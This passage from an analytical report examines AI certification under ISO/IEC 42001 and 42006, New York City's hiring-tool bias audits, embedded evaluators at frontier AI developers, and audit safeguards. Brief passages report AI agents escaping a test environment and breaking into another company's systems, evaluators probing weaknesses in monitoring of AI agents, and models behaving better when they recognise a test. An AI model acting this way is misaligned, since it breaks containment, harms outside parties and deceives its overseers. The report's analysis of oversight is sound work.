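When AWS announced its certificate, the scope covered four services. Bedrock gives customers access to AI models from several companies, Q Business answers questions using a company's own documents, Textract reads text from scans, and Transcribe turns speech into text. The scope did not include Rekognition, Amazon's service for analysing faces, which can probably do people more harm than a tool that reads scans. AWS keeps its current list of covered services on a separate page and may have added more since. A customer who hears only that AWS has an AI certificate could easily assume it covers everything AWS sells.

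AWS's certificate also concerns only how AWS manages Bedrock, while many of the models on Bedrock come from other companies, including Anthropic. A customer who wants to know how Anthropic manages its own work has to read the scope of Anthropic's certificate just as carefully. That certificate dates from January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*.

Smaller providers also get only part of their work certified. Loyalty Juggernaut (2026), an American company that sells software for customer loyalty schemes, announced that the British certification body BSI had certified the AI management system governing its "Agentic Systems portfolio". If the company also used AI to screen job applicants, the certificate probably would not cover that use.

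A company may have a sensible reason for a narrow scope, such as starting with one product. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI certifiers, prevents some abuses. It requires the certification body to make sure that the scope includes all the significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the client has assessed its links to services outside the scope. The software company therefore couldn't certify its ranking model and leave out the people who prepare the training data, but it could certify only the chatbot and leave out the ranking model.

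A buyer can check fairly easily whether a certificate covers the system they are buying. The certificate has to state which version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on, and the buyer can ask to see that version.

### The rules for AI certifiers

ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies (ISO, 2025). NABCB's checklist lists the clauses of the two standards side by side, so readers can tell which rules are new and which are carried over.

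| Subject | Carried over from ISO/IEC 17021-1 | New in ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | No management system consultancy | No consultancy for certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk |
| Internal audits | None for certified clients | No evading the ban by calling the work an "inspection" or "assessment" |
| Outsourcing of audits | Possible, but not to consultancies | Not possible |
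| Liability | Insurance or reserves | Cover in proportion to clients' turnover |
| Auditors | The certification body sets its own criteria | Minimum experience and training, including work with AI |
| Audit time | The certification body needs a documented method | A binding table of audit days |
| Certificate | Certification marks can't go on products | Must state that it doesn't authorise product labels |
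| Who chooses and pays | The client | No change |

The consultancy rules close some gaps. A firm that acts as a client's external data protection officer can't also certify its AI management system. A certification body can visit before the audit to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready, but it can't give advice during that visit or use it to justify a shorter audit. Like the general impartiality rules, the consultancy rules don't bind consultants or compliance platforms such as Delve, which also offered ISO/IEC 42001.

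The clauses in NABCB's checklist require every auditor to have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, a year's experience with AI systems, 24 hours of training, and recent experience auditing management systems. Each auditor must know enough about AI to apply that knowledge in an audit, but the team can divide the technical fields among its members. In a team of two auditing the ranking model, one might understand language models and the other recruitment software.

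These are useful minimums, but a year "related to AI systems" could mean a year of training models or a year of managing the purchase of a chatbot. AI has changed so quickly that experience from 2022 may be of limited use in auditing a company that runs AI agents. Auditors have to keep their knowledge current, but the clause does not specify how much study this requires.

Lead auditors normally need to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but under a temporary exception, three information security audits are enough until the end of 2027. Some exception was unavoidable because otherwise hardly anyone could have led the first AI audits. However, a buyer with an early certificate may be relying on a lead auditor whose experience was mostly in information security.

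A small certification body can hardly buy cover in proportion to the turnover of a large cloud company, so the insurance rule may push the largest clients towards large certifiers, which have more to lose from a scandal. However, the standard gives no ratio of cover to turnover and allows an unspecified "alternative mechanism" in place of insurance. Under the standard, this insurance is also not product liability cover, so it probably wouldn't pay an applicant whom the model had wrongly rejected.

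The last row of the table is the most important because the software company still picks and pays its certification body, and can switch to another next time. ISO/IEC 42006 should help auditors recognise problems with AI systems, but it gives them no new reason to report problems the client would rather ignore, and it doesn't require back-checks.

### How long an AI audit takes

Certification bodies calculate audit time starting from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, from development to monitoring. JSA's *JIS Q 42006*, the draft Japanese edition of the standard, includes the full table. An AI producer is, roughly, a company that designs and develops products containing AI.

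| People in the AI life cycle | Producer (days) | Provider or user (days) | Several roles (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 876–1,175 | 18.5 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28 | 18.5 | 37.5 |

An AI producer with 40 people in the life cycle gets 8.5 days of audit time, more than double the four days that a company of 40 gets for a quality audit. The figures for AI producers appear to match those in ISO/IEC 27006 for information security audits. If so, they reflect certifiers' experience with security audits, and nobody seems to have tested whether they suit AI.

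#### A worked example

One example in the standard is an AI producer with 125 people in the life cycle. It has one AI system, which is used in cars, and gets some of its training data from two suppliers. It operates under two sets of regulations (in the Japanese edition, those of Japan and the EU) and has adopted two controls beyond those in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001.

The table gives 12 days. The second set of regulations adds one day, and the two extra controls add 0.1 each. The 12 days already allow for one AI system, up to five supplier contracts and one sensitive setting, so the AI system, the two contracts and the use in cars add nothing. The total is 13.2 days. At least 70% of that, or about nine days, should normally go on the audit itself and not on planning or writing the report. Each surveillance audit should again take about a third of the total, or 4.4 days.

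The standard also offers a second method, in which the certification body scores the client's business and AI systems, then looks up the percentage to add for those scores. For a very similar company with two AI systems, this method adds between 10% and 50% to the 12 days, for a total of 13.2 to 18 days. Two certification bodies could therefore give quotes nearly five days apart and both cite the standard, and a client comparing prices will tend to prefer the lower quote.

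The second method also allows cuts in audit time of up to 30%. The largest cuts go to companies that work in unregulated sectors, have few AI systems and have adopted fewer controls than Annex A lists, so leaving out controls can make the audit shorter and cheaper. These cuts are hard to reconcile with the annex on audit time, which recommends treating the calculated total as a minimum. ISO (2025) marks the annex on audit time as normative, meaning binding, and the annex with the two methods as informative.

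#### Counting the people who run the system

Another example in the standard is a company that uses one AI system to track the working hours and efficiency of all its 10,500 employees. The certification body counts only the 427 people involved in the AI life cycle. That gives 11 days of audit time, plus one because the company operates in two countries with different regulations. The effect on employees' rights adds no time, because the starting figure already includes time for one sensitive purpose. If all 10,500 employees counted, the total would be 19.5 days.

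Audit length therefore depends mainly on how many people run an AI system, and much less on how many it affects. A company with eight people in the AI life cycle and 10 million users would start from five days. The adjustments can help by adding time, at least where regulation is heavy. In a third example, a medical imaging company with only five people gets 10.3 days because it must follow three sets of regulations and depends on eight outside suppliers.

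Guidance also differs on whom to count. The Japanese edition includes contract staff who work under the management system but excludes external service providers. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an audit firm, recommends including third-party vendors. The client supplies the information used for the count and can also lower the count by narrowing the scope. If all 30 people at the software company worked on AI, a full audit would start from 8.5 days, but an audit of only the chatbot and the four people who look after it would start from five days.

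#### Changes between visits

An AI model can change many times between yearly audits. For high-risk systems and sensitive uses, the annex on audit time sensibly requires the certification body and the client to agree on extra surveillance, which can include measurements that would prompt further review. For example, the software company might agree to notify its certifier whenever it retrains the ranking model or complaints pass a certain number. The certifier would then decide whether to do anything more.

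This is probably the most useful of the new rules, but it relies on clients to report their own bad news. UKAS relied on the BBA in the same way, and the BBA kept quiet about a serious error in one of its certificates.

### The market so far

The ISO Survey for 2025, published in October 2026, was the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001. The totals Global ACI highlighted are for the three largest standards, ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and ISO 45001 (occupational health and safety), which account for about 2.95 million of the 3.28 million certificates, leaving roughly 330,000 for all the others. Information security alone had nearly 97,000 certificates a year earlier, so AI certificates can make up only a small part of the total.

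Certification has plenty of room to grow. A fifth of companies in the EU used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, an introduction to the standard from EVS, Estonia's standards body. Certificate holders already include organisations that few people would think of as AI companies, such as Bahrain's Council of Representatives, whose certificate was announced in February 2026 in SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001*.

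Many certificate holders advertise being first at something. AWS was the first major cloud provider to announce a certificate, and Bahrain's council was the first legislature to hold one. AI Governance Handbook, an anonymous website, credits Anthropic with the first certificate overall, although AWS had announced its own two months earlier. A company that wants to be first has a reason to prefer a quick audit to a demanding one, but this doesn't show that any of these audits were poor.

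The published results of AI audits look very good, but they can't show how strict the audits usually are, because companies rarely issue press releases about their nonconformities. AWS's first surveillance audit ended with no findings. *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (Isle of Man Today, 2026) reports that Dynascale, which sells AI and workforce management software, passed a combined audit for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 with no nonconformities. Both companies may simply have prepared well.

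#### Certificates older than the rules

AWS and Anthropic got their certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. AI Governance Handbook argues that AI certification became credible only in the second half of 2025, once the new standard was in place.

When the early certificates were issued, ISO/IEC 17021-1 already required competent auditors, but there was no common minimum for an auditor's experience with AI or for the number of audit days. AWS describes its certificate as accredited, so its certification body presumably had to satisfy an accreditation body. A company certified in June 2025 may not face another full audit until June 2028. A buyer who is shown an early certificate could reasonably ask who led the audit and how many days it took.

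#### Accreditation and price

Accreditation bodies have since adopted ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB has included it in its checklist, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists it among the requirements for certifiers seeking accreditation in the United States. As with ISO 9001, accreditation is generally optional, so an unaccredited certifier can sell AI certificates without following ISO/IEC 42006.

Buyers can use the table of audit days as a rough check for implausibly cheap certificates. If an auditor costs the certification body $800 a day, even the shortest starting time for an AI producer, five days, would cost $4,000 before overheads and surveillance audits. A certification body that charges $2,000 for everything would be either losing money or cutting the audit short.

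A buyer can also ask a certified supplier how long the auditor stayed, as with quality audits. For a supplier with 100 people working on AI, the auditor should have stayed about 12 days, or 16 if the supplier has several roles.

### The EU AI Act

Some companies will want an AI certificate because they expect it to help with the EU AI Act, which imposes legal duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Software that ranks job applicants generally counts as high-risk. Its provider will have to manage the model's risks, control the quality of the training data, make sure the model is accurate enough for its purpose, keep detailed technical documents, and have a quality management system.

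Much of the work a company does for ISO/IEC 42001 will help it meet EU legal requirements, but the certificate doesn't give a *presumption of conformity*. Under this presumption, the authorities assume that a company following a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Only a harmonised European standard gives this presumption, once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have that status.

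There are good reasons not to treat certification as equivalent to legal compliance. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets its own objectives and can leave out controls if it explains why, but it can't opt out of a legal duty that way. The Act also applies to each high-risk system, and a certificate may not cover the system in question. ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to know the law on AI, which should help it notice obvious gaps but doesn't make the audit a legal assessment.

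The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing a separate quality management standard for the Act, prEN 18286. The draft came out in November 2025, according to a timeline from Nemko Digital, part of the certification group Nemko. If the Commission publishes a reference to the final version, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements. They will still have to show separately that each AI system is accurate and robust enough.

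The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Until then, some customers may accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as the closest thing available. But a certificate issued in December 2026 can remain valid until December 2029, well past both dates. For the last two of those years, the software company could hold a valid AI certificate while selling a ranking model that breaks the law.

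## Audits of AI systems themselves

A bank that wants to know how the software company's ranking model treats job applicants could ask for an audit of the model itself. An AI system audit examines one product and can test it directly. New York City was the first place to require such audits for commercial software, so it has the longest record of how well they work.

### New York City's bias audits

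New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making", according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

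The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio is the share of one group that the tool selects, divided by the share of the group it selects most often. Suppose the bank runs the ranking model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model selects 500 of the men and 300 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for race and for combinations of race and sex.

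This is more definite than anything an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks, because a second auditor with the same data should get the same number. But the auditor and client have a lot of freedom in choosing the data. They can limit it to one region or period if they explain why, and can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of it. If there is too little historical data, they can use test data, and the city has set no requirements for that.

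They can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose nine other employers each ran the model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it selected half of each group. In the pooled data, the model selected 50% of men and 48% of women, an impact ratio of 0.96. The bank may rely on this audit if it contributed its own data, and its applicants would not see the bank's own ratio of 0.6.

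Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on the results of a bias audit. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 can keep using the tool under that law, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The employer normally commissions the audit, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out. The software company could also commission one audit for all its customers. The auditor can't work for either company, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, so auditors have the same conflict of interest as ISO certifiers. No accreditation body oversees them, and the city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence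 to collect and how to interpret it.

### What became of the law

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (under 5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers may still have complied with the law. An employer has nothing to publish if it doesn't use a hiring tool, or if it has decided that its tool only assists recruiters a little. Outsiders can't tell these employers from one that is ignoring the law, and the researchers call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

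For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The interviews took place in late 2023, months after enforcement began, so some of these problems might have been temporary.

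In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, and that they made 13 recommendations.

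DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls were misdirected, according to Employsome, a recruitment website. The city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer was therefore less likely to be caught if it published nothing than if it published a poor audit. The city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

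The state's review was a back-check on the city and found far more than the city had, but it mainly checked enforcement. Nobody seems to have published a back-check of the bias audits themselves, which would mean repeating an auditor's calculations on the same data.

New York's audits are easier to scrutinise than ISO audits because the law makes employers publish the results. This allowed Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) to collect and analyse the published audits in *Auditing the Audits*. Researchers can't do the same with ISO audit reports, which certifiers and their clients keep private.

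### Who audits the frontier developers

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested these models once they were finished, shortly before release, through the same kind of connection that customers use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses risks that arise earlier, while a company is using a new model internally. Apollo Research does such evaluations itself.

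In 2026 evaluators began to work inside the companies. Most of this work has involved METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

| Dates in 2026 | Evaluator and developer | Effort | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | METR at Anthropic | One person for three weeks | Systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents |
| July and August | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Six days on site | A hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents |
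| August to October | METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | How much AI is speeding up AI research |

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the first two visits. In March, METR's evaluator tried to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The OpenAI visit followed an incident in which the company's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

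The third visit took roughly 140 working days. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit of a company with 10,000 people in the AI life cycle would have a baseline of at most 37.5 days and would have to cover the whole management system.

#### Payment and access

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for this assessment. Anthropic did provide free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR relies on donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy.

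In mid-October, while the assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

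*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. METR also discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors would probably have to step aside in similar circumstances. The objection about access seems the most serious, because even an evaluator that takes no fee can't do this research without the developer's permission.

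#### Publishing without permission

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

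METR was free to disagree with Anthropic, and did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Although METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Buyers almost never get this kind of information about an ISO certificate, because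 certifiers don't publish their doubts. Still, readers have to take METR's word for much of the evidence, and METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

### Proposals for better audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. It proposes that auditors examine a developer's whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. It defines four assurance levels. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at level 4 they can rule out serious deception. The best current audits reach only level 1. The paper recommends level 2 as the next goal for the leading developers and says that levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. An audit of a frontier developer today therefore can't rule out the kind of deception that Nissan's foremen practised.

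To limit auditors' conflict of interest, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. To oversee them, it proposes an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would presumably get more work if the plan succeeded.

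Charnock and colleagues focus on evaluators inside the companies. They recommend continuous access, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive information. Anthropic's right to redact anything non-public was much broader. Under their proposal, serious unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board and, if nobody acted on them, eventually to a government body.

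Other plans would have the state license private verifiers. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits over harm. Private bodies may well find it easier than a government agency to hire experts and keep up with the technology. But if developers can choose among licensed verifiers, licensing plays much the same role as accreditation does for ISO certifiers. Legal protection would also make a lenient verifier more attractive, because even an undeserved certificate would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits brought by people its model had harmed.

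An Illinois law, SB 315 (2026), requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to have a third party audit their compliance with the law every year. The developer hires the auditor, and the audit is closer to a management system audit than to a test of a model.

Anthropic's chief executive has also called for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists five elements, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. The earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says the evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models behave as intended. It cites as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges's complaint about voluntary access is that an AI company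 can dismiss its evaluators, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. A law could fix that problem, but it would also have to settle who chooses the evaluators.

### Is the ISO record a fair guide?

There is a reasonable case that audits of frontier AI developers are less vulnerable to these problems than ISO certification. Most ISO certificates go to obscure companies, and hardly anyone reads the audit reports or notices when a company changes certifiers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and journalists and rival researchers closely examine every published assessment. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, journalists would cover it.

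Claims about a model are also easier to check. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. A second evaluator can write 1,000 new requests and count how many the model fails to refuse. The count should be about 10 if the claim is true and about 50 if the model refuses only 95%, a difference that chance would almost never hide. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test the next day at little cost, which is rarely possible with a management system audit.

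But retesting works only if someone has made a claim precise enough to test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies rarely make standardised safety claims that outsiders can verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on the tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, as Nissan's plants did during audits. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes building each evaluation around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. This would do more to address the lack of testable claims than to show whether a model behaves well only on tests.

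Some of the most important claims are about a company's management system rather than the model, such as that the company monitors all its AI agents and that someone responds to the alarms. An evaluator has to check these claims with interviews, records and samples, as an ISO auditor would.

Models also change faster than factories. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. In New York, employers can rely on a bias audit for a year, and the city's guide makes no exception for a tool that its vendor retrains during that year. If the vendor retrained the tool every month, the audit would have tested only one of twelve versions.

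The small number of developers can weaken auditors too. If clients all pay equal fees, a certifier with 2,000 clients loses 0.05% of its income when one leaves, but an audit firm with four loses a quarter. Few people can audit a frontier model, which gives skilled auditors some bargaining power, but they have few other developers to work for if they fall out with one.

New York provides the best evidence that the lessons from ISO certification apply more widely. Its auditors calculate numbers that others could check, and employers have to publish them, but weak enforcement and employers' freedom to decide whether the law applied left most applicants with no results to read. The lessons apply less well to METR's current work, because METR takes no fee and publishes its disagreements. They will become more relevant if laws like Illinois's spread and audit firms start competing for developers'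 business.

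## Safeguards and the evidence for each

Regulators and researchers have tried most of the obvious remedies, but usually on pollution audits, car tests or medical devices. Whether a remedy would work for ISO/IEC 42001 depends largely on how closely AI audits resemble the audits it was tried on.

The example is again the 30-person software company with the ranking model. If everyone there works on AI, a full audit starts at 8.5 days, which would cost the certification body $6,800 at the $800 a day assumed earlier. The other prices in this section are equally rough.

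### Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund

A certification body has a reason to be lenient because the client can replace it. Under an assignment scheme, the software company would send its application to a fund, perhaps run by the accreditation body, and pay the standard price for 8.5 days. The fund would pick a certification body at random from those with suitable auditors and pay it the same whatever the result. The assignment would last the three-year cycle.

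Assigning auditors to companies has the strongest evidence of any safeguard here, because false reports of compliance fell by about 80% under a scheme in Gujarat. But the scheme also included back-checks and higher pay, and its auditors measured pollution. The state required the plants to have an audit, whereas an AI company that dislikes its assigned auditor can give up the certificate or buy one outside the scheme.

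Companies could also try to get a lenient certification body by withdrawing their applications and reapplying. If one body in five is lenient, a company that draws three times has a 49% chance of getting at least one lenient body. To prevent this, the fund would have to hold each company to its first draw.

Running the fund might add 10%, or $680, to the price. The loss of convenience could cost more, because many companies have their information security and AI audits done together and would pay for some of the work twice unless one draw covered both certificates.

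A milder rule would let companies choose their certification body but make them change it every few years. The evidence for rotation is discouraging, because Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were misreporting.

### Back-checks and test purchases

Accreditation bodies mostly see audits they have announced and files the certifier wrote. To back-check certifiers, they would pick perhaps 2% of new ISO/IEC 42001 certificates at random and send their own assessors to each client for three days, within a few weeks of the certifier's audit.

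Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a management system is good enough, so a back-check should focus on facts, such as whether the auditors stayed as long as the file records, whether they interviewed the people listed in it, and whether the test report for the ranking model exists and predates the audit.

Suppose a certification body issues 500 certificates a year and skips much of the work on 10% of the audits. Ten randomly chosen back-checks would have a 65% chance of including at least one of the bad audits, and auditors wouldn't know in advance which audits would be checked. At $2,400 each, the ten back-checks would cost $24,000, or $48 per certificate if all clients shared the bill.

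The certification contract would have to require clients to accept back-checks, because when UNIDO's assessors asked companies to volunteer for a visit, fewer than half agreed. It might also be better for someone other than the accreditation body to do the back-checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, because a bad result can embarrass the accreditation body too.

A test purchase is a cruder check. The accreditation body would register a small company that has a website and a chatbot but no AI management system, and apply for a certificate. An honest certifier would notice the missing system at Stage 1, and the accreditation body should pay the certifier for its wasted time. A certifier that issued the certificate would lose its accreditation.

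The Dubai journalists exposed a certifier that its accreditation body had missed, but they made only one test purchase. No accreditation body seems to have published results from a regular programme of test purchases.

The programme would have to be fairly large to deter leniency by itself. In the earlier example, leniency was profitable unless the yearly chance of losing accreditation exceeded one third, so an accreditation body with 150 certifiers would need to test more than 50 of them a year. At $10,000 a test, that would cost a little over $500,000, or about $3,400 per certifier.

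A careful mill could evade test purchases by accepting only clients referred by a consultant it trusts, so some testers would have to go through consultants. Test purchases would also miss a certifier that conducts a real audit but ignores the findings. Catching that would require setting up a working company with deliberate faults, which would be expensive.

### Unannounced audits and the PIP fraud

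Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants filled with an industrial silicone gel that it had not declared. PIP's *notified body*, the German certification group TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. A notified body is a certifier that an EU country designates to assess products such as medical devices before they go on sale. PIP showed the auditors documents about the approved gel and hid the industrial gel. The fraud came to light in March 2010.

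The EU responded in part with unannounced audits. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make one at least every three years. As adopted, the medical device regulation that followed, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, requires one at least every five years. The notified body must not tell the manufacturer its plan for these audits, and it must test a sample of the products.

The French Labour Code has a more flexible rule for some other products (reproduced in French Business Law's *Article R4313-54*). The notified body decides how often to visit unannounced, taking into account the results of earlier visits and significant changes in production. This would suit AI better than a fixed interval, because an auditor has more to check at a company that retrains its model every month than at one that hasn't changed it for a year.

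Some unannounced audits of the software company could be done remotely. The auditor could call at nine in the morning, ask to see the previous day's logs, and speak to whoever handled the alerts. Half a day of the auditor's time would cost $400. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already allows audits at short notice or without notice, for example to investigate a complaint, but it doesn't make them routine.

No study seems to compare announced and unannounced ISO audits. The PIP case shows how much a company can hide when it knows the audit date, and suggests that a surprise visit could have found the gel. But it also shows that the auditors had good evidence even without a surprise visit.

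According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, the purchase orders that the auditors checked did not show enough approved gel for the number of implants PIP was making. In 2004 PIP bought no approved gel. Comparing the amount of gel purchased with the number of implants made would have revealed the problem, and PIP had not hidden either figure.

An AI auditor can make the same kind of comparison. Suppose the software company says a person reviews every rejection by its ranking model. If the model rejects 2,000 applicants a day and one employee reviews the rejections, that employee has about 14 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The auditor can work this out from the staff list and the event log during an announced visit.

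Surprise visits have limits too. Nissan's foremen needed only a few minutes to move trainees off the line, so a receptionist who keeps the auditor waiting could give staff enough time to hide problems. With one surprise visit every five years, a company could easily hold a three-year certificate without receiving a surprise visit.

### Making certifiers liable to third parties

The women with PIP implants had no contract with TÜV Rheinland, but French courts let many of them claim damages from it. If a rejected job applicant could likewise claim damages from the body that certified the maker of the model used to rank applicants, that body would have to pay for some of the harm caused by a lenient audit.

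The litigation has been slow. A court in Toulon held the notified body and another company in its group liable in 2013 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). An appeal court reversed the judgment, but in 2018 the Cour de cassation quashed the reversal and sent the case to Paris. In a separate case in February 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay each plaintiff €3,000, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). With more than 13,000 women involved, that comes to at least €39 million.

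In its main rulings, on 25 May 2023, the Cour de cassation held that a notified body must examine the devices, check the manufacturer's purchasing records or visit unannounced if it has evidence that a device may not meet the rules. In PIP's case, the evidence included the missing gel and repeated problems with sterilisation and the handling of complaints.

The court also found that the auditors of TÜV's French subsidiary had played down the problems they recorded and recommended keeping the certificate, while growing closer to PIP. Victims outside the EU could also claim, because the CE mark had given them confidence. One appeal court had held that the duty to make unannounced visits began only in September 2006. The Cour de cassation called this contradictory, because the gel purchases were already too low before then.

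*Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland's response, argues that the company was a victim of the fraud, as the criminal courts found in a final ruling. It adds that the company's job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test implants, and that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine business records.

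These are fair points, but they don't conflict with the French ruling, which applies only when there are warning signs. That limit seems sensible for ISO audits too. An auditor doesn't have to suspect every client, but should follow up on evidence they already have.

Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV stressed that the court had quashed all or part of the 2021 appeal judgments and sent the case to Lyon, where the outcome could be appealed again. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two later rulings, from 2024, that again allow claims against a certifier that should have made unannounced or prompted inspections.

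#### Would liability make AI certifiers stricter?

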